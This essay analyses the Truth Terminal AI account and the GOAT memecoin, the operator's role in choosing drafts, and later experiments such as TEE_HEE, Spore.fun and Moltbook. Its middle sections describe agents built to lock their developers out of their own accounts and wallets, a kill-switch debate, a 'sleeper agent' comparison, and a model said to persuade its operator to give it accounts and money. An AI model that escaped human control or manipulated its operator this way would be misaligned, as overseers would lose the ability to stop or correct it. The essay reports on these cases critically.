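The GOAT gift accounts for most of the early stories about the bot's wealth. When GOAT's market capitalisation was just under $300 million, the gift of nearly two million tokens was worth almost $600,000 on paper, which fits Blockworks' report that the wallet held more than $500,000. The gift passed a million dollars once the market capitalisation passed about $500 million, which is presumably where the "AI millionaire" that Agnew mentions came from. At the peak it was worth about $2.7 million. If the wallet had kept every token, they would have been worth about $28,000 in October 2026.

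The wallet figures don't include any GOAT that Ayrey bought for himself, which should be counted separately. Any profit on it would be his own ordinary trading profit, although his bot was promoting the coin.

By early 2025 the wallet looked much richer. CryptoRank describes over 500 donated tokens worth $43 million, but adds that selling them quickly would have essentially killed the projects behind them. The wallet had Marta's problem with several hundred coins. If the donor of a little-known coin gives away half the supply, the recipient can't sell even a small part of it without wrecking the price. So the $43 million is a poor measure of what the wallet could buy.

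Fartcoin is the source of the only large sum that anyone seems to have turned into money. Its origin resembles GOAT's. *What Is Fartcoin?* (Rabbit, 2026) traces the coin to a conversation between two copies of Claude in the Infinite Backrooms, and Fortune reports that an unidentified person launched it on pump.fun. On 19 December 2024, Fartcoin was worth about $1 billion, nearly twice as much as GOAT. It later peaked above $2 billion and then, by Rabbit's figures, fell 92%.

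In early January 2025, Ayrey and a finance committee discussed how to manage the wallet without disrupting the market. According to his account, relayed in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*, they then accepted an anonymous offer for part of the Fartcoin and sold it over the counter, directly to a buyer instead of through a pool.

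The Foghorn example shows why this was sensible. If Marta sold her 2 million tokens privately at $0.27 each, she would get $540,000 instead of $500,000, the buyer would pay less than the market price, and the price in the pool wouldn't move. But the buyer might then sell into the pool himself. This is probably why the Fartcoin sale came with a condition that the tokens be "held responsibly", which Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*. It is hard to see how anyone would enforce that against an anonymous buyer.

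Despite the precaution, the price fell sharply after the sale, according to Jacob (2025) in *FARTCOIN Crashes After $25M Sell-Off, Trust in Terminal of Truths Shaken*. Traders can react to the news that a famous holder is selling even if none of its tokens reach the pool.

Jacob's $25 million is a rough figure, and it may be the tokens' market value rather than what the buyer paid. If the buyer paid close to that amount, the private sale brought in hundreds of times as much as Andreessen's grant. The sale is also far better evidence of real wealth than any of the market capitalisations, because a buyer agreed to pay for those particular tokens.

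Ayrey also founded Upward Spiral, which *AI Bot Wins $50K Bitcoin from Marc Andreessen* describes as a decentralised lab for AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). Investors reportedly put $500,000 into it, though that figure is unconfirmed. If they did, it was real money and shows that Truth Terminal's fame helped Ayrey raise funds, but it shouldn't count as part of the bot's fortune because it went to his organisation.

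### Who gained and who lost

How much people lost when GOAT fell from $1.36 billion to $14 million depends on what they paid for their tokens, and the total isn't necessarily $1.3 billion. Somebody who paid $50 for tokens, saw them reach $1 million and still holds them has lost at most $50. The money buyers paid went to whoever sold them the tokens.

Memecoins pay no dividends, so one trader's cash profit has to come from other traders. Luo and colleagues similarly model manipulators and the people who copy their trades as players in a nearly zero-sum game. Fees leave traders as a group with a slight loss. In September 2025, pump.fun took 0.95% of each purchase or sale on the curve, and another 0.3% went to the coin's creator. The craze also increased Solana's transaction fees, which reached $4.5 million on one Wednesday in October 2024, according to McGrath.

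The traders who profited bought early and sold before the fall. Their names are mostly unknown, because a blockchain records wallets, not people, and one person can own many wallets. It's also unclear how well the coin's creator did. Marino and colleagues found that pump.fun creators systematically sell before graduation, and a creator who did that with GOAT would have missed nearly all of the rise.

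Anyone who bought GOAT when its market capitalisation was above $14 million and still held it in October 2026 had lost money. Squiffs reported a capitalisation of $19 million soon after the endorsement, so even a follower who bought right after reading the first news reports, ahead of almost everybody else, would have lost about a quarter of their money by holding until then. Someone who bought at the peak and held on would have lost 99%.

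Other buyers lost money to outright fraud. In October 2024 attackers took over Ayrey's X account and used it to sell a coin. They needed only his login, because his followers had just watched a coin based on one of his bot's jokes become worth hundreds of millions of dollars on paper and were ready to believe it could happen again.

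## How much of Truth Terminal was Andy Ayrey?

On 20 October 2024, Truth Terminal posted that "grouops" of meditating monks had seen images of goatse. Many traders took the spelling mistake as proof that a human was typing and sold their GOAT. According to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*, the selling cut the coin's market capitalisation by more than $150 million. The price fell nearly 60%, to $0.21, before recovering to $0.39.

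The typo was poor evidence that a person was typing, because language models learn from text that contains people's typos. Ayrey said Truth Terminal's spelling got worse the longer it read Twitter in one session, which is plausible for a model that imitates its prompt. But the traders had good reason to care who was typing, since the story that an AI had picked GOAT was much of what set it apart from thousands of other joke coins.

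Ayrey answered them on 21 October. He wrote that Truth Terminal "writes all of its own tweets" and added, "I do not inject messaging into its prompting." He also disclosed that he held 1.25 million GOAT, then worth about $490,000, which gave him a financial interest in being believed. He promised not to sell until he had published more about the project. Even if his statement is true, it doesn't cover who chose the drafts, and he seems to have had the most day-to-day influence through that choice.

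### What he put in

Accounts agree that Ayrey supplied the training text but differ on what it contained. Pirate Wires reports that it was mostly his own messages to Claude, skewed by a coding error. According to *truth terminal a reconstruction of events*, he used about 500 of the strangest conversations from the Infinite Backrooms, plus his paper on the goatse religion. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* lists the conversations, the paper and material from the darker parts of the internet.

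The figure of 500 conversations may be a garbled version of the 500 megabytes that Ayrey mentioned to Agnew. If the figure is right, he picked about one in 18 of the site's 9,000 conversations before the account had posted anything.

Blockworks dates the paper to 20 April 2024 and names Claude as co-author. In a post that IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey* quotes, Ayrey wrote that the goatse meme entered the model "via my process of writing a shitpost of a research paper". Two chatbots made up the religion, but Ayrey decided to write it up and train a model on the result. That decision probably shaped the account more than his approval of any single post did.

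Ayrey also set up the prompt and built the tools, including the imitation command line from which the model posts. His claim that he did not inject messaging is hard to square with how the account came to endorse GOAT. The LessWrong reconstruction gives this sequence and links to each post:

- 10 October, 10:11 pm: Truth Terminal posts about a new species called Goatseus Maximus.
- 11:17 pm: an X user sends it a link to the newly created coin.
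- 11 October, 1:16 am: Ayrey asks it directly whether it endorses the coin and would buy any.
- 1:28 am: Truth Terminal endorses the coin.

The Information reported that the bot hyped the coin immediately and without prompting from Ayrey. But if the sequence above is right, the bot endorsed it more than two hours after the link and twelve minutes after Ayrey's question. The reconstruction has errors elsewhere (according to a correction on the page, Ayrey prompted Claude and did not fine-tune it), but the times with links are easier to trust than the rest because anyone can check them.

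Ayrey's question to the model named GOAT and raised the idea of endorsing it. In his defense, he asked in public, as anybody might have, and left the answer to the model. Traders were also pressing the account about the coin, so it might well have endorsed GOAT without him.

### What he let out

In mid-July 2024, Ayrey wrote on X, "There's no unsupervised posting yet," according to Know Your Meme. IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight*, an article about Andreessen's grant, describes his role as approving the bot's posts and deciding whom it interacted with.

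An operator who decides which strangers get an answer also decides which conversations can continue. A Blockworks article speculates that Ayrey nudged the account toward Andreessen, because hundreds of opportunists had been pitching tokens to it for months and yet it singled out a billionaire. The argument is weak, because in early July the account was three weeks old and had about 40 followers, so Andreessen had little competition for its attention. Ayrey also didn't need to nudge the model, since he only had to approve its replies.

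Blockworks reports that in early July the account accused Ayrey of having an affair. If he was approving every post at the time, he approved that one even though it was unflattering, which suggests that he was choosing posts for being funny or strange. That fits his remark to Agnew that he navigates "down into branches of novelty".

Ayrey's role in October is harder to establish. Ettinger reports that he was monitoring the account in real time and told people he had deleted just two posts, both containing the goatse image. An operator who approves every post in advance should rarely need to delete one, so some posts may have been going out unchecked by then, or he may have changed his mind about two he had approved. Blockworks wrote that month that he still approved the posts, and Protos wrote that he had admitted his AI was semi-autonomous and often relied on human discretion.

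After the GOAT boom, Ayrey told Agnew, in the present tense, "I select branches on this, find the salient parts and create completions." In 2025 he was still talking about things he didn't let Truth Terminal tweet. His statements show that he curated the account in July 2024, after the boom and again in 2025, but not that he approved every post. The evidence conflicts most for October, when the most money was at stake.

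Several publications described Truth Terminal as running itself. Squiffs called it "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence" but mentions its operators later in the same article. IQ.wiki claims the bot works "without human involvement" but quotes Ayrey on the same page about building its tools and managing its wallet. The LessWrong reconstruction says it posted autonomously from 17 June, which contradicts what Ayrey wrote a month later.

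The X user who called the posts curated in a note of 20 October was trying to correct one such claim. The user marked a post as containing a factual error and an unverified claim, but Birdwatch Archive (2024) doesn't include that post's text or record whether X showed the note to readers. As evidence, the user linked to Know Your Meme and two news stories about Andreessen's grant. These are good sources for how the account worked in July, but they can't show that it still worked that way in October.

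### The login, the wallet and the off switch

Ayrey said in October that he had the login to Truth Terminal's X account but did not post from it. His word is the only evidence for this, because the logs that could show who sent each post belong to him and X.

A public session log quoted in the reconstruction gives Ayrey's claim a little outside support. In it, the model types the posting command followed by a long post about a dream of being a machine learning model stuck in a loop. The post ends, "I am very grateful to be human." The log supports his claim for that post, and many other posts have a similar voice. But it doesn't rule out that he typed a few himself, and a few would be enough to benefit an operator with a fortune in GOAT.

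Ayrey's role is clearest in the wallet, which he has never claimed the model controlled. On 21 October he wrote, "The wallet of truth_terminal is managed by me," and promised to transfer it to a trust or something similar. He also called giving the bot the ability to transact "the least interesting part" of the project. IQ.wiki puts the bot's holding at 1.93 million GOAT. Ayrey's own 1.25 million, which he said were gifts he had never traded, bring the total to 3.18 million, or about 0.3% of the supply. Blockworks got the same percentage from blockchain records.

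Ayrey could also edit or stop the program, and he edited it when he built the crypto filter.

Other tasks also depended on Ayrey. Protos' *Crypto's most popular AI 'bot' Truth Terminal can't launch its own website* describes his claim that the bot had created a website for GOAT and helped to register its domain name. The registration went through his two-factor login, and a person had to fix a technical problem with the registrar. The bot clearly couldn't have finished the job alone, but it may have produced the text or the commands, so Protos goes a little far in concluding that it did none of the work.

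### How much can a person do just by choosing?

Suppose that 5% of a model's drafts are good, meaning that a stranger would find them funny enough to share. If a program posts the first draft every time, one post in 20 is good. Now suppose that a person reads 20 drafts and posts the best. Each draft has a 95% chance of being bad, so the chance that all 20 are bad is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The chance of at least one good draft is therefore

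1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Followers now see almost 13 times as many good posts from the same model. With 45 drafts to choose from each time, 90% of posts are good. The operator can also post only good drafts by reading until one turns up, which takes 20 drafts on average, or a couple of minutes. An operator with good taste can therefore turn a mostly dull model into a reliably funny account without writing any of the posts.

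One way to measure the operator's share is to count bits, the unit of information theory. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Narrowing 16 drafts down to one takes four such questions, so the operator contributes 4 bits per post. If the model writes a 30-word post by picking each word from about eight equally likely ones, each word takes 3 bits and the whole post takes 90. By this count, the operator supplies less than 5% of the information in the post.

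The operator's choices can matter even when they add little information. If 5% of drafts are good, posting only those takes about 4.3 bits of selection per post, but it raises the share of good posts from 5% to 100%. The bits measure how far the operator narrowed the options, not how much followers cared about the result.

Ayrey's method may have been stronger than picking among finished drafts. Selecting branches and creating completions means choosing a promising piece of text, having the model continue from it in several ways, and choosing again. If he does this in four stages with four branches at each, he reads 16 fragments, but he has steered among 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible posts. That is 8 bits instead of 4, for less reading. (All these numbers are illustrative. How many branches Ayrey usually looked at isn't known.)

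Selection can also make a rare theme look like an obsession, as it did with Marta's coin. If goatse appears in just over 4% of drafts, and the operator chooses each post from 16 drafts and always picks one with goatse when there is one, about half of the posts will be about goatse.

But selection can't add anything that is missing from the drafts or remove anything that is in all of them. When Ayrey found that every branch promoted the coin, he could only post about the coin or not post at all. Likewise, if every draft sounds like a crude teenager, choosing among them can't make the account sound like a professor. Features like these have to come from the training text, the prompt or the replies that the program feeds in.

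However, the model could read its old posts and was likely to repeat their jokes. A theme that recurs in every draft may therefore have begun as a choice Ayrey made a month earlier, even if he has since stopped favouring it. Followers have a similar effect when they reply mostly to posts about goatse. On 21 October, Ayrey described this as "audience reinforcement" that puts evolutionary pressure on the character.

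No posts mentioned goatse in the account's first weeks, though Ayrey remembered the model favouring the subject from the start. If even a tenth of the drafts had mentioned it, the chance that 50 unselected posts would all omit it would be about 1 in 200. So either Ayrey was holding those drafts back, or the model favoured the subject much less at first than he remembered, or something in its input changed in early July.

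The reconstruction favours the last of these. On 5 July the account announced that its main source of new information was now a board on 4chan, and three days later it mentioned goatse in reply to a stranger who had written about "deep shitposts". The essay compares this to a sleeper agent, a model that hides a behaviour until a trigger sets it off. A single coincidence is weak evidence for this. If the model did start reading 4chan, somebody had probably connected it, and Ayrey was the only person known to have been building tools for it.

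### Performer, partner or mark?

Ayrey can be seen as performing through a model. Protos comes closest to this view. Its article *Marc Andreessen's crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* accuses Truth Terminal of starting a wave of "AI-washed marketing", in which projects use a thin layer of AI to look sophisticated. A lot supports this view. Ayrey's chats and paper shaped the character, he chose among its lines, he held the login and the money, and the character's tastes were largely his.

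Unlike a ventriloquist, Ayrey often didn't know what the model was about to say. Some of its output was unwelcome, and he built a filter to stop it from doing something it kept doing. A better comparison might be an improviser who takes suggestions from an unusual audience, but in that case part of the act comes from someone else.

Truth Terminal can therefore be read as a joint work. The model produced nearly all the words, while Ayrey supplied the material and the setting and used his taste to choose among the drafts, much as a photographer gets credit for choosing which one of 500 frames to print. This reading fits the evidence best, partly because it is broad enough to fit almost any evidence. It covers a model whose operator rejects one draft in 100 as well as one whose operator rejects 99. Calling the account a joint work is accurate but leaves open how successful it would have been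 without Ayrey.

Ayrey has often favoured a third reading, in which the model persuaded him to act for it. His 21 October summary of the project includes the line "misaligned language model persuades human (through humor/charisma/turing test)", and the human then gives it an X account and builds it tools. He also told Agnew that it had persuaded him "through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness". He described something like an existential crisis after the model's early outputs, which he joked would keep him awake for a week.

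He did these things after reading the model's text. In that sense the text did persuade him, whether or not the model wanted anything.

There are reasons to be careful, though. Ayrey told a podcast that he had decided to "play the role" of a gullible researcher, and someone who chooses to act persuaded has mostly persuaded himself. Someone who reads a few hundred outputs from a model that imitates people will also probably find one that reads as a plea for its life. If he acts on that one and ignores the others, he has chosen the request as well as granted it. Ayrey also has an interest in this version, since it makes a better story than a man editing tweets. Protos has an interest in its own version too, because its readers like to see AI hype debunked.

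The three readings may also each fit a different period. Ayrey could have been moved by the model in the spring, performed with it in July, and struggled to keep up with it in October, when thousands of traders were writing its input.

### The missing drafts

The best evidence of how much Ayrey contributed would be a log of the rejected drafts. For each post, it would need to record the full prompt, every draft, which one Ayrey chose and whether he edited it.

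If Ayrey was mainly performing, the posted drafts should look very different from the rejected ones. For example, Goatse might appear in 40% of posts but only 3% of rejects, and the prompts might change just before important moments such as the endorsement. If the account was more of a partnership, the rejects should have the same voice and fixations but worse jokes. If the model persuaded Ayrey to give it an X account, a wallet and money, requests for them should appear repeatedly, in fresh sessions with neutral prompts, before he had offered any of them.

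The log would also show how many of the model's drafts endorsed GOAT after Ayrey's question. If 19 of 20 did, the endorsement resulted from the model's input and Ayrey merely passed it on, but if only one did, he made the decision by choosing that draft.

No such log appears to be public. The Infinite Backrooms site has published some of Truth Terminal's sessions, including the one with the dream about being a machine, but they leave out the branches that Ayrey abandoned. In October 2024 he promised a research paper, a roadmap and an artist's statement, and the paper would have been a natural place to include those branches.

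Outsiders could learn a good deal without the old drafts if Ayrey gave them the model and its prompt. They could generate 1,000 new drafts, mix them with real posts, and have people who had never seen the account rate them all. If the raw drafts scored about as well as the posts, his choices added little. If only one in 20 did, his choices were most of what made the account good. The model and its inputs have changed since 2024, so the results would apply more to the account now than to the weeks when it won its audience. A log of those weeks would have to come from Ayrey's own computer, where he could have edited it.

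## Can an account prove that nobody is steering it?

Ayrey could promise not to post as Truth Terminal, but he couldn't prove he was keeping the promise because he still knew the password. In 2024, a group from the AI company Nous Research and the crypto software developers Teleport and Flashbots tried to solve this problem with TEE_HEE, an account whose password no human had seen. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* (2024) explains the method and cites Truth Terminal as an example of an account whose independence followers had to take on trust.

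### Locking the developers out

TEE_HEE ran inside a trusted execution environment, or TEE, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read or alter while it runs. The developers set up an email account and an X account, and the program then took both away from them:

1. It opened a web browser, logged into the email account and checked that there was no way to recover a lost password. Then it generated a new password inside the TEE and switched the account to it.
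2. It logged into X and changed that password too. It made the captured email account the contact address, and it removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
3. It obtained an access token, which lets a program post without going through a browser.
4. It began posting every 30 minutes.

The program had to take control of the email account first. Anyone who controls an X account's email address can request a password reset, so if the program had changed only the X password, the developers could have retaken the account within minutes.

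The wallet was simpler to secure, since the program generated the key to a wallet on Ethereum, a blockchain, inside the TEE and never sent it out. The developers therefore couldn't access either the login or the wallet key. They also couldn't edit the program while it ran, and because it posted on a timer, nobody was approving drafts.

### How an outsider can check

Outsiders can't see into the TEE any more than the developers can. They have to rely on remote attestation, a signed certificate that shows which program is running there. TEE_HEE's certificate has four main parts:

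- a hash of the whole software package and its starting settings (a hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing one letter of the file changes the code);
- a space that the program fills in itself, where TEE_HEE put its X username just after changing the password;
- a description of the hardware, which shows whether its built-in software is a version known to be secure;
- a chain of signatures that leads back to the chip's maker, Intel.

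A sceptic can read the published source code to check that it takes over the account and keeps the password secret. She then builds the program herself and compares its hash with the one in the certificate. If the hashes match and Intel's signature is valid, the program in the TEE is the one she read. Without the username, a developer could show a genuine certificate for an honest program that had nothing to do with the account.

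Few followers will ever do this, so most trust that somebody else has. The announcement also made the job harder than necessary. It had "TODO" in place of the locations of the certificate and two of the software images, although a link near the end led to the certificate's measurements.

### What the certificate can't show

The language model ran elsewhere. TEE_HEE sent its prompts to OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to models, and the developers acknowledged that they were trusting it to do so faithfully. If somebody at OpenRouter had replaced the model's answers with their own text, TEE_HEE would have posted that text and its certificate would still have been valid.

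People also wrote the code and the prompt. If Marta put "mention Foghorn often" into Lighthouse Keeper's prompt and then locked the program in a TEE, a sceptic who read the code would find the line. But she could instead run forty versions of the account privately for a month, each with a slightly different, innocent prompt, and lock in the one that happened to mention Foghorn most. The certificate would be genuine and the code would contain nothing suspicious, because she would have steered the account only by choosing a version before the launch.

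The protection also lasted only seven days from launch. The program then printed the passwords to a log that the developers could read, in case they needed to rescue the account. At one post every half hour, TEE_HEE could make at most 336 posts in that time. The certificate described the moment just after the password change, so it could still pass a check on the tenth day while a human was typing the posts. Only readers who had noticed the seven-day rule in the code would know this was possible.

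The developers could also have ended the experiment at any time by unplugging the single machine that TEE_HEE ran on. Nous Research published its description while the account was live, so it includes the plan for the end of the week but not the outcome. The plan was to recover the account or pass it to a new AI owner.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) distinguishes "intelligence autonomy", the kind AI researchers usually mean, from "execution autonomy", the kind blockchains offer, where nobody can stop or change a program as it runs. TEE_HEE gained a good deal of execution autonomy for a week, but this had no effect on how capable the model was or whether anyone would want to read what it wrote.

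### Agents that had to pay their own way

Spore.fun, launched on 25 December 2024, used the same approach for longer and with money at stake. Marvin Tong and Phala Network, a project that rents out TEEs, set it up as a survival contest. Each agent ran in a TEE, created its own X login there and launched a coin on pump.fun. If the coin reached a valuation of $500,000, the agent could have "children", new agents with slightly altered copies of its settings. If the coin fell short for too long, the agent was supposed to shut itself down.

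In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the experiment for four months. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, about 94% of them replies to other accounts. They also traced the coins on the Solana blockchain and held two one-hour interviews with the core developers. They counted 13 descendants over four generations. By 18 May 2025 all 13 had died out, leaving only the original agent, with a coin valued at $1.1 million and about $114,000 in its wallet.

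The agents needed more human help than the rules suggested. Traders known as snipers watched the wallets that paid for launches and bought up each new coin before anyone else could. The developers responded by spreading each launch over seven candidate coins. When ordinary buyers complained, the developers had the agents make trial launches, abandon any that attracted suspicious buying, and publish a coin's address only once trading looked normal. They also kept a kill switch that could stop any agent. Hu and Rong ask whether agents that need this much human help are really operating in the wild.

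It is less clear whether anyone steered the posts. Hu and Rong write that no human directly controls an agent after its launch, but they don't describe checking an attestation. Their claim seems to rest on the design and on what the developers told them. The developers had an interest in the answer because the agents paid Phala for computing. Hu and Rong are also too trusting about Truth Terminal, which they credit with raising Andreessen's money independently and issuing GOAT, although Ayrey was approving posts that July and somebody else made the coin.

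Strangers certainly did some steering. The program stored every reply an agent received and used them in later posts. Trolls found that if they repeated an insult often enough, the agent would start repeating it. In Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), *Trustless Autonomy*, a developer recalls people spamming an agent about "Betty's token" until it believed it owned the token. A TEE doesn't prevent this, because it stops people from altering the program, and here the program was working as written.

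Two of the agents, Adam and Eve, had identical code but reacted differently when a developer proposed adding "community DNA" to their offspring. Adam posted that he wanted no human-interaction features in his children, while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong attribute the split to the different replies in each agent's memory, but chance could also explain it. If each agent had a 50% chance of agreeing to the proposal, they would disagree half the time. Asking each agent twenty times would have been a much better test.

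### Why anyone wants an account they can't control

Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people with experience of deploying such agents and analysed ten recorded talks and panels. The main motive they found was distrust of other people. One developer said traders trust these agents because the "private keys are held by agents, not humans, so it won't be dumped". Truth Terminal's followers had the same worry when they sold GOAT over a single typo. The interviewees were mostly builders and founders, though, so the study is better evidence of what sellers think buyers want than of what buyers want.

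Some interviewees doubted that the agents were very independent. A manager at a crypto finance firm pointed out that the models don't run on a blockchain and that the agents mostly interact on centralised platforms. A game developer said that most agents would collapse if somebody cut off their data feeds or their access to outside services. X can cut off access to its platform for any agent whose audience is there.

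The study's central problem is whether developers should keep a kill switch. Without one, nobody can stop an agent that starts doing harm, which is a real risk because language models are unreliable. But a kill switch leaves the developers in control, so buyers still have to trust them. TEE_HEE's seven-day release was a compromise that let the developers recover the account if something went wrong, but after a week they could no longer prove that they hadn't taken it back.

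### Counting owners

Most AI-run accounts have no certificate, so outsiders have to judge from what they can observe. The largest attempts to do this focus on Moltbook, the forum for AI agents.

The security firm Wiz got into Moltbook's database within days of the site's opening. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to only 17,000 people, or about 88 agents each. A short script could register unlimited agents, and the site didn't check whether an "agent" was an AI. Wiz was also able to rewrite a live post. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that the leaked access tokens let outsiders act as somebody else's agent. Even an owner who never interfered therefore couldn't vouch for what the agent had posted.

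The figure of 88 is easy to misread because most of the 1.5 million registered agents were probably idle. Li's study of the forum, *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that only 55,932 agents, less than 4% of those registered, had written anything in the first fortnight. Li also identified 18,651 owner accounts, which would mean about three active agents per owner.

Owning an agent is also different from steering it, and somebody with 88 agents has less time for each. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The database supports that conclusion about ownership, but it can't show who decided what the agents posted.

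### Reading the clock

Li's timing test scores each agent by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap, so an agent that keeps to its timer gets a low score.

Suppose two agents each post six times in 20 hours. The first leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours, and the second leaves gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16. Both average 4 hours, but the standard deviation is about 0.6 hours for the first and 6 hours for the second. Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives scores of about 0.16 and 1.5. The cut-offs are 0.5 and 1, so the test classifies the first agent as autonomous and the second as human-influenced.

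Only 18% of agents had the five posts needed for a score. Of these, the test classed 15.3% as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced.

The site's shutdown may have distorted these figures. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, with no human prompting, could have 20 gaps of 4 hours and one of 44 hours because the site was down. Its average gap would be 5.9 hours with a standard deviation of 8.5 hours, which gives a score of 1.4, so the test would wrongly class it as human-influenced. Any agent that kept a strict four-hour schedule before and after the shutdown would score above 1, however long it had been posting during the fortnight.

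Li mentions removing gaps of less than a second but not the gap from the shutdown. If that gap stayed in, the 54.8% includes some agents that nobody was prompting. The gap can't have affected many of the agents that first posted after the initial collection period, which make up about two thirds of all agents in the data. But earlier agents probably make up a larger share of those with five or more posts. Li has published the code and processed data, so somebody could rerun the test without the gap.

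The same problem affects the study's best check on its method, the finding that most of the first agents to post after the restart had irregular timing. Any of them that had also posted before the shutdown would have a very long gap on record, which could make their timing look irregular. People did have to reconnect their agents by hand, so the finding is probably not just an artefact, but it is weaker evidence than it looks.

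The paper's account of the shutdown is also inconsistent. It gives the length as 44 hours, but its start and end times are almost 68 hours apart. The introduction gives a start date one day later, 1 February, which would fit the 44 hours. According to one passage, agents with human prompting returned first. According to another, agents on timers returned first because they didn't need reconnecting, which contradicts the explanation that every agent needed it. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with a lot of help from AI tools and warns that errors may remain.

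Two other checks gave no support. Li found practically no link between irregular timing and promotional wording, or between irregular timing and the kind of X account that owned the agent. Li takes this to mean that each signal picks up a different kind of human influence, but it could equally mean that some of them don't pick up any.

### Who started the viral posts?

Li also compared how common each of the six viral themes was before the breach and after the restart. One theme was a lobster religion called Crustafarianism.

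| Theme | First agent's timing | Fall after the restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | irregular | 2.5-fold | human |
| Crustafarianism | irregular | 2.9-fold | human |
| Promoting crypto | irregular | 2.5-fold | human |
| Hostility to humans | in between | 7.2-fold | human |
| Talk of "my human" | unknown | 3.9-fold | suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | unknown | 1.6-fold | mixed |

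Only four of the first agents had a timing score, which weakens the finding that none was clearly autonomous. If 15.3% of agents are autonomous, four agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time. All four also posted their themes before the shutdown, so the gap in posting could have caused a high score for any that continued afterwards.

The declines after the restart don't settle the question either. Li treats a drop of more than half as a sign that people had been keeping a theme going. But talk of "my human", which Li traces to topic suggestions in the instructions Moltbook gave to agents, fell by almost three-quarters. Themes can also fade because everyone has heard them. There are good reasons to suspect human involvement in the viral posts, including how easily anyone could fake one, but the timing data adds less support than Li claims.

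Uncertainty about who is writing also affects other research on Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that no agent kept a dominant position for long and that agents barely adapted to feedback. It describes the agents as autonomous, but if people were prompting many of them, these results partly reflect those people losing interest in a new website.

### Fooling the clock

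Li argues that a regular rhythm is hard to fake because it would take a person sustained effort. That is true of a person who posts by hand, but Marta could choose 42 posts on a Sunday afternoon and use an ordinary scheduling tool to send one every four hours for the next week. Her score would be close to zero even though she chose every post.

Mechanical timing can even be a sign of a human campaign. Four Moltbook accounts wrote about 32% of the comments in the first part of Li's data, nearly all on one day. When two of them commented on the same post, the second comment typically came 12 seconds after the first. Li concludes that they were probably running on one person's script, although their comments were more varied than a single script would suggest.

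An account that runs without human intervention can also post at irregular times. Most of the Spore.fun agent's posts were replies, whose timing depends on when strangers write. Li leaves comments out of the test for this reason, but replies are a large part of what accounts do on X, so leaving them out could mean ignoring nearly everything an account posts there.

Timing can't show whether a person chose a post from several drafts. A signature could be better evidence. Nous Research mentions that an agent could sign each message with a private key, so that followers would accept only signed posts as the AI's own. If the key stayed inside a TEE and the program signed only text the model produced, the operator could keep the password but couldn't pass off his own writing as the model's.

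The program could also number every draft before signing it. If followers saw only drafts 12, 31 and 58, they would know that the operator had held back at least 55 others. With this system, Truth Terminal's followers could have checked within minutes whether the model had written "grouops", and estimated how many drafts Ayrey threw away.

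## What became of the crypto accounts that followed Truth Terminal?

Truth Terminal already had an audience when a stranger created the GOAT token. After GOAT took off, other operators launched accounts and tokens together, so each account had something to sell from its first post. Launching them together also makes a token's price a less reliable sign of what people thought of the posts, because the operator could be trading too.

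*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) dates the start of this wave to October and November 2024. The combined value of AI-agent tokens peaked in January 2025, and by the middle of the year the tokens had lost 88% to 99% of their value. Two of the paper's three authors work for Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, which may be why its conclusions are mild given these losses.

### Ready-made agents

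Eliza, a free software kit later renamed ElizaOS, was one of two products that made these accounts quick to set up. It provided the software that ran them. Gao and colleagues' shortest example starts an agent in eleven lines of code, most of which just name existing parts, such as a model, a character file and a database. Ready-made components connect the agent to X, Discord and Telegram, so to set up a new account, an operator mainly has to write a new character.

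An Eliza agent can't trade without an optional trading plug-in, whatever its posts suggest. Yu and colleagues point out that outsiders can't see which plug-ins an agent has.

Virtuals, a platform on the blockchain Base, supplied the coin. Each agent gets a wallet and a token, which starts on a bonding curve much like pump.fun's. Buyers have to pay in VIRTUAL, the platform's own currency, so every launch creates some demand for it, even if people soon lose interest in the agent.

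More than 17,000 agents had launched on Virtuals by September 2025, and very few became known. If a hundred did, which is probably an overestimate, that would be about one in 170. Yu and colleagues picked ten investment projects to study, favouring those with the most users or the most valuable tokens, and only two came from Virtuals.

Most of the agents were also simple. The Virtuals team told the researchers that there were "not a ton that are advanced execution level", and that most only connected a model to a few outside services. The team thought the successful ones had founders who gave their real names and knew a lot about trading. If that's right, an agent's success depended more on its founder than on its software.

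### How operators earned

Suppose Marta issues a coin for Lighthouse Keeper. She keeps 100 million of the billion tokens and arranges to receive 0.3% of every trade. If people trade $20 million worth in the first month, she gets $60,000 in fees, whether the price goes up or down. If the last price was one cent, her tokens are worth another $1 million on paper, but to turn them into cash she would have to sell them, probably to her own followers.

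The two kinds of income give Marta different incentives. She earns fees when people trade, so she benefits from anything that makes them trade, including a scandal. She also benefits from a high token price, but only until she has sold her holdings. She can earn both kinds of income even if her followers don't make money.

### ai16z: a fund presented as run by an AI

ai16z launched in late October 2024 on a new platform called daos.fun. The name played on a16z, the abbreviation for Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Shaw Walters, the programmer who started the project, introduced it in *ai16z week1* as "the first AI fund", led by an AI version of Andreessen. ai16z's launch text carried the signature "Marc AIndreessen, Founding AI". The real Andreessen mentioned it on X, and its market capitalisation reached nearly $100 million before falling to about $50 million, according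 to The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z* (2024).

The AI was supposed to learn whose advice to trust. Members of the fund would recommend coins, and the program would calculate how much it would have made by following each recommendation, then raise or lower the member's score accordingly. Members who held more of the fund's tokens would also have more influence, which partly undermines the scoring, because someone with a terrible record could buy more influence.

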